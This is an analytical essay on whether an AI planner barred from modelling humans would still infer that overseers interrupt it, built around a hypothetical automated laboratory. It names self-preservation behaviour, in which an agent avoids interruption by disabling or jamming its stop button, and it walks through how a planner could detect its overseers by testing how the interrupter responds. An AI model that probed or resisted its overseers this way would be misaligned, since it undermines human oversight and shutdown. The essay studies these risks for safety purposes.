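# Whether a capable planner infers its overseers despite a ban on modelling humans

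## The ban on modelling humans and the objection to it

Under a ban on human modelling, developers try to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that never learns to predict what people believe, want or will do. They hope such a system could not deceive or manipulate anyone, however good it became at chemistry or engineering. One objection is that this ignorance would not last. People switch AI systems off, correct them and retrain them, and a capable system might work out from the traces that something is overseeing it, and then find reasons to resist.

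The rule applies to planners, which are systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. A chess program does this when it works through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. A planner makes its predictions with a world model, which takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. Programmers can write the world model for chess by hand because the rules determine which position follows each move. But a planner that works on the physical world has to learn most of its world model from data, which may include people.

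A human model is whatever part of the world model predicts people. A delivery planner that expects fewer customers at home on weekday mornings has a crude human model, although nobody set out to build one. A far more sophisticated model could predict which lie a particular engineer would believe.

Overseers are the people who watch a planner and can stop, correct or retrain it. An interruption is any halt, pause or override from outside, and a shutdown is an interruption that nobody lifts. Overseers can also intervene less visibly, by changing the planner's data, its reward, its internal activity or its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training sets).

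### Why keep people out of the model

Most research on making advanced AI safe relies on systems that model humans. Human values are hard to write down, so developers let the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) name five well-known research programmes that have human modelling in their basic set-up, including value learning and debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge). They wanted more work on approaches that avoid human models, and their most developed argument for it is about auditing.

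Suppose developers ask an advanced AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They first test it in a sandbox on made-up city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics. The developers must then decide whether to build one. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the system couldn't have tailored it to people's judgment. If the system also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have designed for the judges' approval as much as for the city's needs, and the developers have no check other than that approval.

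A little probability makes this exact. Assume, for simplicity, that every good design also looks good. Then, over the designs that the system might produce,

P(good | looks good) = P(good) / [P(good) + P(bad but looks good)].

If 60% of a system's designs are good and 5% are bad but attractive, a design that passes the audit has a 92% chance of being good. If the share of attractive bad designs rises to 30% and the share of good ones stays at 60%, that chance falls to 67%. Knowledge of human judgement lets a system raise the share of attractive bad designs, and the system will tend to do so wherever they are easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies past tests instead of the material. As the pupil's score improves, it becomes a poorer measure of what they have learned.

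A ban would not make audits fully independent. Developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again also select for flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is much weaker, because it happens once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can select for such flaws every time it searches for an answer.

Their next argument starts from ordinary programming errors. A bug could turn a bounded task into the unlimited pursuit of an objective with the wrong sign. The result would be bad if the objective was about puzzles, but worse if it was about human preferences, because the system would then work against those preferences with detailed knowledge of what they are. The first advanced system will probably differ somewhat from its intended design, so it matters how bad similar designs would be.

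Kumar and Garrabrant worry most directly about manipulation, writing that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A good psychological model makes it much easier to hack into supposedly secure systems, hide intentions and exploit people's mistakes. Their claim is too strong for AI in general, since a bank's credit-scoring formula predicts people but is nowhere near manipulating them, because it doesn't plan. The claim is much more plausible for a planner, which searches for actions that lead to its goal. A human model lets it foresee the results of more actions, including getting an engineer to agree.

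Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive. They conclude that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. The worst outcome lies between the two, where a planner builds its own makeshift model of people that nobody designed or checked. The objection predicts that a planner under the ban will do this.

### The behaviorist genie

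Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, set out a more specific proposal on Arbital, an online reference site. He borrows the term "genie" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie cannot model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which described what people do and not their inner mental life. Such a genie could still understand matter extremely well. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example that it might still be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

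The ban would reduce several dangers at once. The genie could not skilfully deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would not simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer, which Bostrom calls mindcrime. It would be worse at redesigning itself, since the ban may also cover its own mind. And it would not reason about distant hostile superintelligences, whose imagined threats might otherwise influence it.

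The proposal limits how well the genie may model humans but doesn't forbid human models entirely. Arbital allows, as a special case, a better model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as it is too poor for psychological manipulation. A genie could therefore know that it has operators, and roughly what they want from it, without breaking the rules. Anyone who objects that a planner is bound to discover its overseers has to specify how much it would learn about them.

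Yudkowsky offered the ban as only a partial solution. The genie would still need most of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resistance, and the ban is very severe because it rules out many obvious ways to make progress on the rest of the safety problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more dismissive in a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. He doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine that developers who had more or less solved AI control would then run into trouble because their AI started thinking about people. He thought such a flaw would be a sign of a deeper problem that would show up in some other way. The argument from bugs partly answers him, because developers will not know for certain whether they have solved control, and a planner ignorant of people does less damage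 if they have not.

### A laboratory with a stop button

Automated laboratories suit a planner that is good only with matter. In the "self-driving" laboratories that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes, an algorithm selects the next experiment based on earlier results, translates it into a protocol, runs it on automated equipment, analyses the data and repeats the cycle. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) presents one that makes air-sensitive powders in a glovebox and whose search for solid ionic conductors covered 19 metals. A wrong command there can wreck equipment or endanger someone, which is a good reason to have people nearby with a stop button.

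Suppose a laboratory of this kind operates under a strict ban on modelling humans. Its planner knows physics and chemistry but has no data about people, including e-mails, camera images, staff rotas and scientific prose. Real laboratories are far from meeting this condition, since they increasingly use agents built on language models, which learn from human writing. Human operators can interrupt any step, and they interrupt 1% of them. Hazardous steps, such as heating a sealed vessel close to its pressure limit, are 5% of all steps and receive 80% of the interruptions. The remaining interruptions have more routine causes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, mentions maintenance and upgrades alongside imminent danger as reasons to turn an agent off.

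Over 10,000 steps the log would look like this:

| Kind of step | Steps | Interruptions | Share interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Other | 9,500 | 20 | about 0.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The figures are invented. A hazardous step is about 76 times as likely as any other to end in an interruption, so the planner's own records contain a strong pattern, although they include no mention of a person.

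The example is an easy case for the ban. The planner works with physical matter, a sample's conductivity measures success without human approval, and nobody asks the planner to persuade anyone. If the ban fails here, it is very unlikely to do better in a planner that runs a company.

### Data, models and use

Developers could apply a ban on modelling humans to the planner's data and domain, the models it forms, or how it uses its knowledge when planning.

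*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a restriction on data and domain called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's inner workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. Hubinger expects such a model to be much worse at tricking people than one with complex models of human behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest something similar when they contrast a virtual world generated by a program with human text and video as sources of data. In the laboratory, this rule keeps the e-mails and the staff rota from the planner, but it does not limit what the planner infers from the data it does receive. Hubinger also points out that a model that considers only its sandbox could still create other models that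 consider things outside it.

A behaviorist genie is restricted in how it models people. The planner may receive the full log of interruptions, but its world model may represent them only in an approved form, such as a rate for each kind of step, and never as the actions of someone with beliefs and plans. Arbital calls this kind of limit an epistemic exclusion, meaning that the AI does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. To enforce it, developers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including any that looks like a model of something else.

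A restriction on use, the least familiar of these, appears in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a repost of design principles from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. Its "Behaviorism" entry forbids predictively accurate models of other minds, while its "Domaining" entry limits each search to its own subject. Under "Domaining", a system may hold a rough model of its operators but should not reason about them while it works out how to build a molecular manipulator-head. The laboratory planner might therefore know that operators stop hazardous steps, but choose its route to a new compound without using that knowledge.

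People who argue about "the ban" often mean different restrictions. If the laboratory planner infers that it has overseers, a ban that only withholds data has failed at its purpose. A ban on models has failed only if what the planner infers about its overseers is more detailed than the approved class of models permits. A ban on use still holds as long as the planner doesn't use what it inferred when it searches for plans.

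### The objection, link by link

Spelled out, the objection makes four claims about the planner:

1. It learns that interruptions occur, and roughly when.
2. It attributes them to an agent, something that pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it, and not to a fixed mechanism such as a thermal cut-out.
3. It infers detail about that agent: what the agent can see, what it knows, how it could be misled.
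4. It finds a reason to resist.

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, gives the best short argument for the claim about detail. He considered a system trained to answer questions, which might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Hiding information about humans would make that prediction harder, and he granted that a system with no such information could not reuse a human model for its answers. But he thought leaks were inevitable in practice, because an observer can learn from human artefacts something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He also distrusted the strategy as "security through obscurity", because it relies on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a system that keeps getting better at finding things out. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, noting that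 even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

Christiano also allowed that moderate leakage might be fine. This concession is important because a planner that knows only that something stops hazardous steps is still far from knowing how to fool it.

A separate literature covers the motive to avoid interruption, and most of it does not depend on human models. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a learning agent that expects reward from a sequence of actions and may therefore learn to avoid interruption, for example by disabling the stop button. The agent needs to know what the button does, but not who presses it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues more generally that if an agent treats its goal as settled, the standing possibility of a human override lowers the expected attainment of almost any goal it might have. The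 agent then has an instrumental reason to make overrides rarer, because rarer overrides help it achieve its goal.

Each of the four claims can be true while others are false. The laboratory planner might learn the 16% and the 0.2% perfectly but attribute them to a pressure sensor. It might infer that an agent is involved without inferring what that agent believes or overlooks. Or it might understand its operators very well and have no motive to stop them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods, including the widely used Q-learning, already produce agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Clark exempts agents that are genuinely uncertain about their own goals. A planner can also have the motive without recognising its operators as agents, if it mistakes them for a faulty relay and plans around the relay.

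So only skilled deception of the overseers, the outcome the ban exists to prevent, requires all four claims to be true, and a restriction that reliably makes one of them false is enough to stop it. For cruder resistance, the planner needs only to know that interruptions occur and have a reason to avoid them. Withholding data about people does little to prevent that, because the 100 interruptions in the laboratory's log happened during the planner's own experiments.

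## What a planner must learn about interruptions in order to plan well

The objection first claims that the planner learns that interruptions occur. Developers might try to prevent this by deleting every interruption from the log before the planner trains on it. In the laboratory, the planner would then expect every heating step to finish, although operators stop 16% of the hazardous ones, and its schedules would keep going wrong. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that shows how much performance a planner loses by not knowing about interruptions.

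Richens and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent needs an internal representation of the world if it has to reach many different goals that take many steps. Their theorem bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no such representation, because an agent can consult the world itself.

### A minimum standard of accuracy

The theorem describes the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and each possible next state then follows with a fixed transition probability, P. In the laboratory, for example, the starting state could be a sealed vessel ready for heating, the action heating it close to its pressure limit, and the next state a run that an operator has paused. P is then 0.16. We assume for now that operators always let the planner resume.

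A goal is either an ordered list of subgoals (such as loading the vessel, heating it and cooling it again) or a choice between several such lists. Its depth n is the length of the longest list. An agent with failure rate δ reaches a goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 45% of the time.

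Suppose an agent keeps its failure rate at or below δ on every goal of depth n or less. Then its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper and as the agent gets better. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, so even an agent that reaches such goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode accurate probabilities.

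Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training. It could be a network that turns situations straight into actions, with no separate world model. They claim only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that it plans with it. A planner does use a world model, by definition, so for planners the theorem adds a minimum accuracy that the model must meet, including in its estimate of the interruption rate.

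### Reading the rate off the planner's choices

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the planner is asked to heat the sealed vessel 20 times, returning to the same starting state after each heating. With its first action, it must commit to one of two outcomes, either that operators will interrupt at most k of the heatings or that they will interrupt more than k. It succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs.

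After that first action, the planner can't improve its odds. It returns to the vessel, heats it and repeats, and the number of interruptions follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and a probability of 0.16. The best first action therefore depends only on which outcome is more probable. When k is 2, the better choice is "more than two", which has a 64% chance, and when k is 3, it is "at most three", which has a 60% chance. A planner that always chooses correctly switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 3, and anyone who sees it switch can estimate the interruption rate at 3/20, or 15%, without watching any of the heatings.

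An imperfect planner may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two outcomes are close in probability. With δ = 0.1, the outcome it picks must be at least 90% as probable as the better one. At k = 3 the chances are 40% and 60%, so it has to switch there. With δ = 0.4, it could choose the less probable outcome at k = 3 and switch at k = 4, which would give an estimate of 20%. The general bound is much looser than the example requires. For 20 heatings and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 8.6 percentage points, but the actual error is 1 point.

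*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler choices also work, using only goals that offer two fixed sequences. For example, a planner could be offered a choice between one interrupted heating and a series of uninterrupted ones. If each heating has a 16% chance of being interrupted, the chance of ten uninterrupted heatings is 17.5% and the chance of eleven is 14.7%, so a perfect planner prefers the series at ten but not at eleven. An observer who sees only these two choices can infer that the interruption rate is between 15.6% and 16.5%.

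Ordinary scheduling poses similar choices. Suppose a planner must choose between a synthesis with eleven hazardous steps in a row, which any interruption would ruin, and a slower route with a 16% chance of success. It can choose correctly once by luck, but it will not get many such choices right unless its estimate of the interruption rate is roughly accurate.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of their procedure on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They built a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Yet at a goal depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents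 Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate over the test goals, so it also covers a planner that is good at most of its goals and very bad at a few.

### How long the goals must be

For rare events, a small error in percentage points can still mean ignorance. If the true interruption rate is 0.1%, an estimate of zero is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a planner that relies on it does not expect interruptions at all. A better test is whether the bound fixes the rate to within half its value. Setting the error bound at P/2 or less and solving for the depth gives

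n ≥ 1 + 8(1 − P) / (P(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1, the 16% rate for hazardous steps requires a depth of about 48. The laboratory's overall rate of 1% requires about 880, and a rate of 0.1% would require about 8,900. A series of m heatings has a depth of 2m + 1, since each heating adds one subgoal for carrying it out and another for its result. These depths correspond to about 24, 440 and 4,400 heatings. Each series would contain roughly four interruptions on average.

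The laboratory's log contains 500 hazardous steps, so a series of 24 is modest. A planner that handles such series well must know roughly how often they stop early. Assuming competence over thousands of steps is much more demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent that acts only on the current state and the goal cannot hold any fixed failure rate at unlimited depth unless it is optimal. They showed this by repeating a goal on which the agent falls short. If it reaches that goal only 95% as often as the best possible agent, it completes three repetitions in a row at most 86% as often, which is already below the 90% that δ = 0.1 requires.

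Lu and colleagues therefore stopped requiring the agent to be competent everywhere and tested one transition at a time. An agent that passes the either-or tests for a particular transition must know its probability, however badly it does elsewhere. Their tighter error bound also cuts the depth needed for the 16% rate from 48 to 19. In a maze with 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. A laboratory planner could likewise know the interruption rate for the heating steps it relies on every day but not for a step it rarely takes.

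Knowledge of the interruption rate is guaranteed only at these depths or above. Below a depth of 48, the planner may still know the 16% rate exactly, for instance because it counted the interruptions in its own log. Developers therefore cannot keep it from learning the rate just by giving it short goals. Under the theorem, a planner cannot do well on long series of hazardous steps without having learned how often those steps are interrupted. If the developers delete the interruptions from the log, the planner will either do worse on those series or recover the rate from something else, such as the number of half-heated samples.

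### Short horizons, single goals and hidden states

The guarantee does not cover a planner that never looks beyond its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal must come true immediately after the first action, even an optimal agent's choices put no bounds on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the best action, and where all actions have the same effects, every choice is best whatever the probabilities are. A laboratory planner that only tried to avoid an interruption on its next step would need to prefer other steps to hazardous ones, but it would not need to know that the rates are 0.2% and 16%. It would plan research poorly, though, because many experiments are worth doing only for the later experiments they make possible.

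How much a planner must know also depends on the variety of its goals. *General agents contain world models* concerns an agent that can take on many goals, and a planner with only one needs to know less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the number of bits that the best policy for a single reward contains about the world is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, or less than half a bit for each of the 100 pairs of state and action. A planner that knew little about interruptions could therefore run a laboratory that always made the same powder in the same way, but not one that searches for new materials.

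The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the state exactly and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. For randomised agents the failure rate must be below one half, since an agent that tossed a coin between the two outcomes would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent and reveal nothing. The error bound is looser as well. With δ = 0.1, the depths needed to fix an interruption rate to within half its value are approximately:

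| Interruption rate | Original theorem | Test of a single transition | Randomised planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 48 | 19 | 137 |
| 1% | 880 | 333 | 2,360 |
| 0.1% | 8,900 | 3,333 | 23,700 |

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the planner, so a planner that could not see interruptions would still have to know how often they occur. This is because Cifuentes's goals concern the true states and have no time limit. The planner can act at random until it happens to have heated the vessel 20 times, and it can succeed without ever finding out that it has. Only its first choice requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an optimal planner may not need the true probabilities at all.

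Filtering the log is an intermediate case. If developers hide the interruptions and score the planner on the conductivity of its samples, its world model doesn't need to represent "interrupted", but it does need to predict how often a heated sample turns out badly, and interruptions contribute to that rate. Nayebi derives a general rule that, to be competent, agents with limited observations must make the distinctions that their goals test, but need not make any others. Filtering can therefore change how interruptions appear in the world model, but it cannot remove their effects from the planner's predictions without making the planner worse at its job.

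### Permanent shutdowns and changing overseers

Richens and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Cifuentes all assume that every state can be reached from every other. This assumption allows for a pause that operators later lift, but not for a permanent shutdown, because no action leads out of that state.

The proof then fails because a planner that operators shut down during the sixth heating never gets to the seventh. It can complete a series of 20 only if no shutdown happens before the last heating, so it can never have more than one shutdown in a series. Its choices between "at most k" and "more than k" still reveal whether a heating is more likely than not to end in a shutdown, but they don't narrow the probability any further.

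Another of Nayebi's results partly fills this gap, because it does not require the planner to return to where it started. The planner chooses between betting that the next heating ends in a shutdown and entering a lottery with known odds. It should bet on the shutdown whenever the lottery is less likely to win. Repeating the choice with K lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced shows where the planner switches, which gives an estimate of the shutdown rate. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the failure rate averaged over the choices. This requirement is strict, since with ten lotteries the average failure rate must fall to just under 0.2% before the guarantee places a 16% shutdown rate within 8 percentage points.

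The guarantee also applies only to a planner that is good at bets about its own shutdown. Practical goals could require something similar, such as when the planner must choose between a quick synthesis that a shutdown might end and a slow one with known odds. But evidence about permanent shutdowns is harder to get than evidence about pauses. The planner's own log records the pauses it has resumed from, but it can learn about permanent shutdowns only from the records of other runs or from its developers. A planner might therefore predict pauses very well but be almost unable to predict shutdowns.

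The other assumption that overseers are likely to violate is that interruption probabilities are fixed. Suppose a cautious operator stops 30% of hazardous steps, a relaxed colleague stops 2%, and each oversees half of the steps. The overall rate is 16%, but the rate on any given shift is either 30% or 2%. A theorist can make the probabilities fixed again by including the operator on duty in the state, but the planner can't observe which operator that is.

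Nayebi also covers the case where two hidden conditions look the same at present but call for opposite, confident bets on the same test. An agent with a low enough average failure rate must then keep the two conditions apart in its memory. Under either operator, the best bet on a single heating is that it will finish. But the chance of at least one interruption in a series of five heatings is 83% under the cautious operator and 10% under the relaxed one, so the best bets are opposite. A planner whose goals involve such series must therefore remember enough to tell which condition it is in, which it could do by checking how many of its recent hazardous steps went through.

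A planner can learn that interruption rates differ between the two periods without knowing about operators. The labels "strict period" and "lenient period" would be enough, and a worn pressure sensor that engineers replace halfway through the year could produce the same two rates. The transition probability is 0.16 whether a person presses the stop button or a relay trips. Richens and colleagues point out that when two parts of the state change together, an optimal agent need not know which causes the other, because the same transition probabilities fit both directions. Nayebi adds that even knowing the exact rates is not enough to tell whether a particular interrupted heating would have finished if it had been ten degrees cooler.

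To do well on long and varied goals, then, the laboratory planner has to predict the resumable interruptions that affect them. It can do that with a table of interruption rates for each kind of step and each kind of period. The table doesn't represent any person, so a ban on human models would permit it.

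## Telling an overseer from a mechanism

A planner can predict its interruptions from a table of rates without inferring their cause. According to the objection, a capable planner will look for the cause and conclude that an agent is responsible. It could do this without any concept of a human, because it only needs to compare two explanations of the same record. The device hypothesis is that a fixed mechanism turns inputs into outputs, while the agent hypothesis is that the outputs are whatever best serves some goal. In the laboratory, the inputs are the steps the planner runs, and the output for each step is either to interrupt it or to let it finish.

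### Scoring devices against agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things from their physical make-up and others from beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to predict from a goal, even though it reacts to each position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

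An observer who applies the test needs only the system's inputs x and its outputs y. The observer lists possible devices, gives each device d a prior weight w(d), and works out how probable the outputs would be if that device had produced them. The weighted sum is the probability of the outputs if the system is a device:

M(device) = Σ w(d) · P(y | x, d).

The sum for agents runs over possible goals u, and for each goal the observer first has to work out which actions would serve it best:

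M(agent) = Σ w(u) · P(y | x, u).

An agent in this sum takes a best action most of the time and a different one with probability ε. The observer averages over all values of ε, so a clumsy agent can still count as one. Orseau and colleagues give devices and agents equal prior weight, and Bayes' rule then yields

P(agent | x, y) = M(agent) / [M(device) + M(agent)].

They tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, through which an experimenter steered a triangle. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each sum gave to the triangle's path, so lower is better and a lead of 2.3 means odds of ten to one.

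| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, by more than 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Detour to a balloon, 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
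| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The triangle on the detour took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but it was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and few fixed rules would have led there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because "turn right at a wall" predicts its path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

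The result for the path with two balloons depends on Orseau and colleagues' assumption that the agent could change its goal along the way. Without that assumption, the agent's score was 92.1, and the device became the better explanation. A planner that expected one constant goal might likewise mistake two people for a machine when a cautious laboratory operator hands over to a relaxed one.

The thermostat is the borderline case. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature close to the setting. These descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the test hardly favours either. Much safety equipment is similar. For example, a relay that cuts the heat above a certain pressure could equally be described as an agent that wants the pressure to stay low.

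### What five interruptions can establish

Suppose the laboratory planner begins with two explanations of its log. If interruptions are random, they strike all steps alike, and 5% of them fall on hazardous steps. If they are selective, 80% do. An interruption on a hazardous step is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable under "selective" as under "random", while an interruption on any other step is only 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, times as probable. After h interruptions on hazardous steps and k on others, the odds in favour of "selective" are

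prior odds × 16^h × 0.21^k.

Five interruptions on hazardous steps multiply the odds of "selective" over "random" by 16^5, which is 1,048,576. A planner that began by thinking "selective" a million times less likely than "random" would now think it slightly more likely. The real log also contains interruptions on other steps, which slow this shift a little. Ten interruptions in the usual mix, eight on hazardous steps and two elsewhere, multiply the odds by about 190 million. The planner would see ten interruptions in roughly 1,000 steps.

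The planner could not know the figure of 80% in advance, but one more interruption would make up for that. If it starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, five interruptions in a row at hazardous steps multiply the odds by about 530,000, and a sixth raises the factor to about 9 million. The planner must also think of sorting steps by hazard. If it had 1,000 equally plausible ways to sort them, the right one would start with a thousandth of the weight, and two or three more interruptions would make up the difference. A planner that knows chemistry would probably consider hazard early anyway, because pressure limits affect its own experiments.

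So the planner can learn very quickly that its interruptions are selective, but this does not show that an agent is causing them. A fixed gas alarm that halts the equipment whenever solvent vapour passes a threshold would produce the same log as the operators if vapour escaped on 16% of hazardous steps and 0.2% of the others. Every interruption would then be equally probable under both explanations, so a longer log would not change the odds between them.

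The test from *Agents and Devices* would at first favour the alarm. On the full log of 10,000 steps, a device with one unknown interruption rate for hazardous steps and another for the rest scores about 373, where lower is better. An agent that wants to stop every hazardous step scores about 1,810, because it would have let 420 of the 500 hazardous steps through by mistake. The agent hypothesis needs a better goal, such as preventing vessels from bursting, and the planner would have to know which steps were really about to burst one.

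A planner with an excellent model of physics might work that out from the temperatures and pressures just before each stop. The ban doesn't restrict its knowledge of physics, which helps it recognise a purpose in the interruptions. But a good enough pressure relay would respond to the same danger, so the planner would again have two explanations that fit equally well.

### Whether the interrupter adapts

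*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that can separate the two. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug designed for it, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. The earlier test considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify such a rock as an agent. *Discovering Agents* adds that compression helps little when a system has very few possible behaviours, because their descriptions are already short. This makes it hard to judge an interrupter from only a few steps, since it only ever presses a button or leaves it alone.

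Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, with a probability of 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start to head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does equally well at first, but it keeps turning right after either change.

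The mouse has to find out about a change before it can respond. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish a change to a single trial, which the mouse cannot anticipate, from a change that holds over many trials, which it can learn about from earlier trials. They also show how to tell what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese stops responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

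The laboratory planner could start with a new synthesis route whose dangers no known alarm covers. For example, old ether can contain explosive peroxides, and distilling it to dryness concentrates them without any warning from a pressure gauge or gas sensor. An operator who knows chemistry would stop that step. If the step is interrupted, the planner can rule out the gas alarm but not every fixed rule, because the laboratory's software may contain a list of forbidden distillations that the planner has never triggered.

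A new route changes the situation but not the effect of an interruption, so it only approximates the test that Kenton and colleagues describe. A closer test would use a laboratory reaction that stays under control only while a coolant pump runs, and a stop button that also cuts power to the pump. Interrupting the reaction would then cause the accident that interruptions normally prevent. An alarm wired to the stop circuit would still trip, but operators who understood the reaction would let it run or cool it by hand before stopping it.

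New equipment would allow a safer test. Suppose the laboratory replaces its vessels with ones that withstand twice the pressure, so that heating to the old limit is harmless. A relay with the old threshold would still interrupt 16% of these heatings, while operators who care about bursts would interrupt perhaps 0.2%, the same rate as for any other step. Twenty uninterrupted heatings would then favour the operator explanation by about 31 to 1, and fifty would favour it by about 5,500 to 1. The planner would learn much more from these fifty heatings than from thousands of steps with the old vessels, because the two explanations now predict different interruption rates.

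Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat differently from Orseau and colleagues. An existing thermostat would not change its behaviour if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to the gas alarm. If its threshold changes a week after each new type of vessel arrives, the alarm is still a fixed mechanism on any given day, but the pattern over months shows that something keeps adjusting it. A planner that correctly identified the alarm as a device could therefore still discover the engineers.

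A planner can infer that an agent is interrupting it without knowing anything about that agent's beliefs, and this alone changes what the planner should expect if it tampers with the equipment. Jamming the stop button ends the interruptions if a relay causes them, but an agent may look for another way to stop the planner, such as cutting the power.

### What the planner would have to try

The proofs in *Discovering Agents* assume that the investigator can experiment freely. To test whether one variable affects another, the investigator varies the first and holds all variables except those two fixed. The investigator must also be able to change how each part of the system responds to the others, and any agents present must be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues leave the discovery of agents from observation alone to future work.

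A laboratory planner can test some possible causes of its interruptions but can only observe others. It chooses its own steps, so it can repeat a heating step fifty times or try a new solvent, and much of this would look like ordinary research. It cannot hold the staff rota fixed or control what the operators have heard from their colleagues. The most informative experiment would change what the stop button does, but rewiring the button to see how the interrupter reacted would already interfere with oversight of the planner.

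Passive records could still be enough in favourable cases. Laboratories change their vessels, suppliers and procedures for their own reasons, and each change is an experiment the planner did not have to run. If interruptions at the old pressure limit stop when stronger vessels arrive, the planner has roughly the evidence it would have sought. The inference is weaker than in a controlled experiment because other things may have changed in the same week. For example, if a technician installed a new relay along with the vessels, the planner would be wrong to conclude that the interrupter had adapted, although it could still correctly suspect that an agent was involved somewhere in the process.

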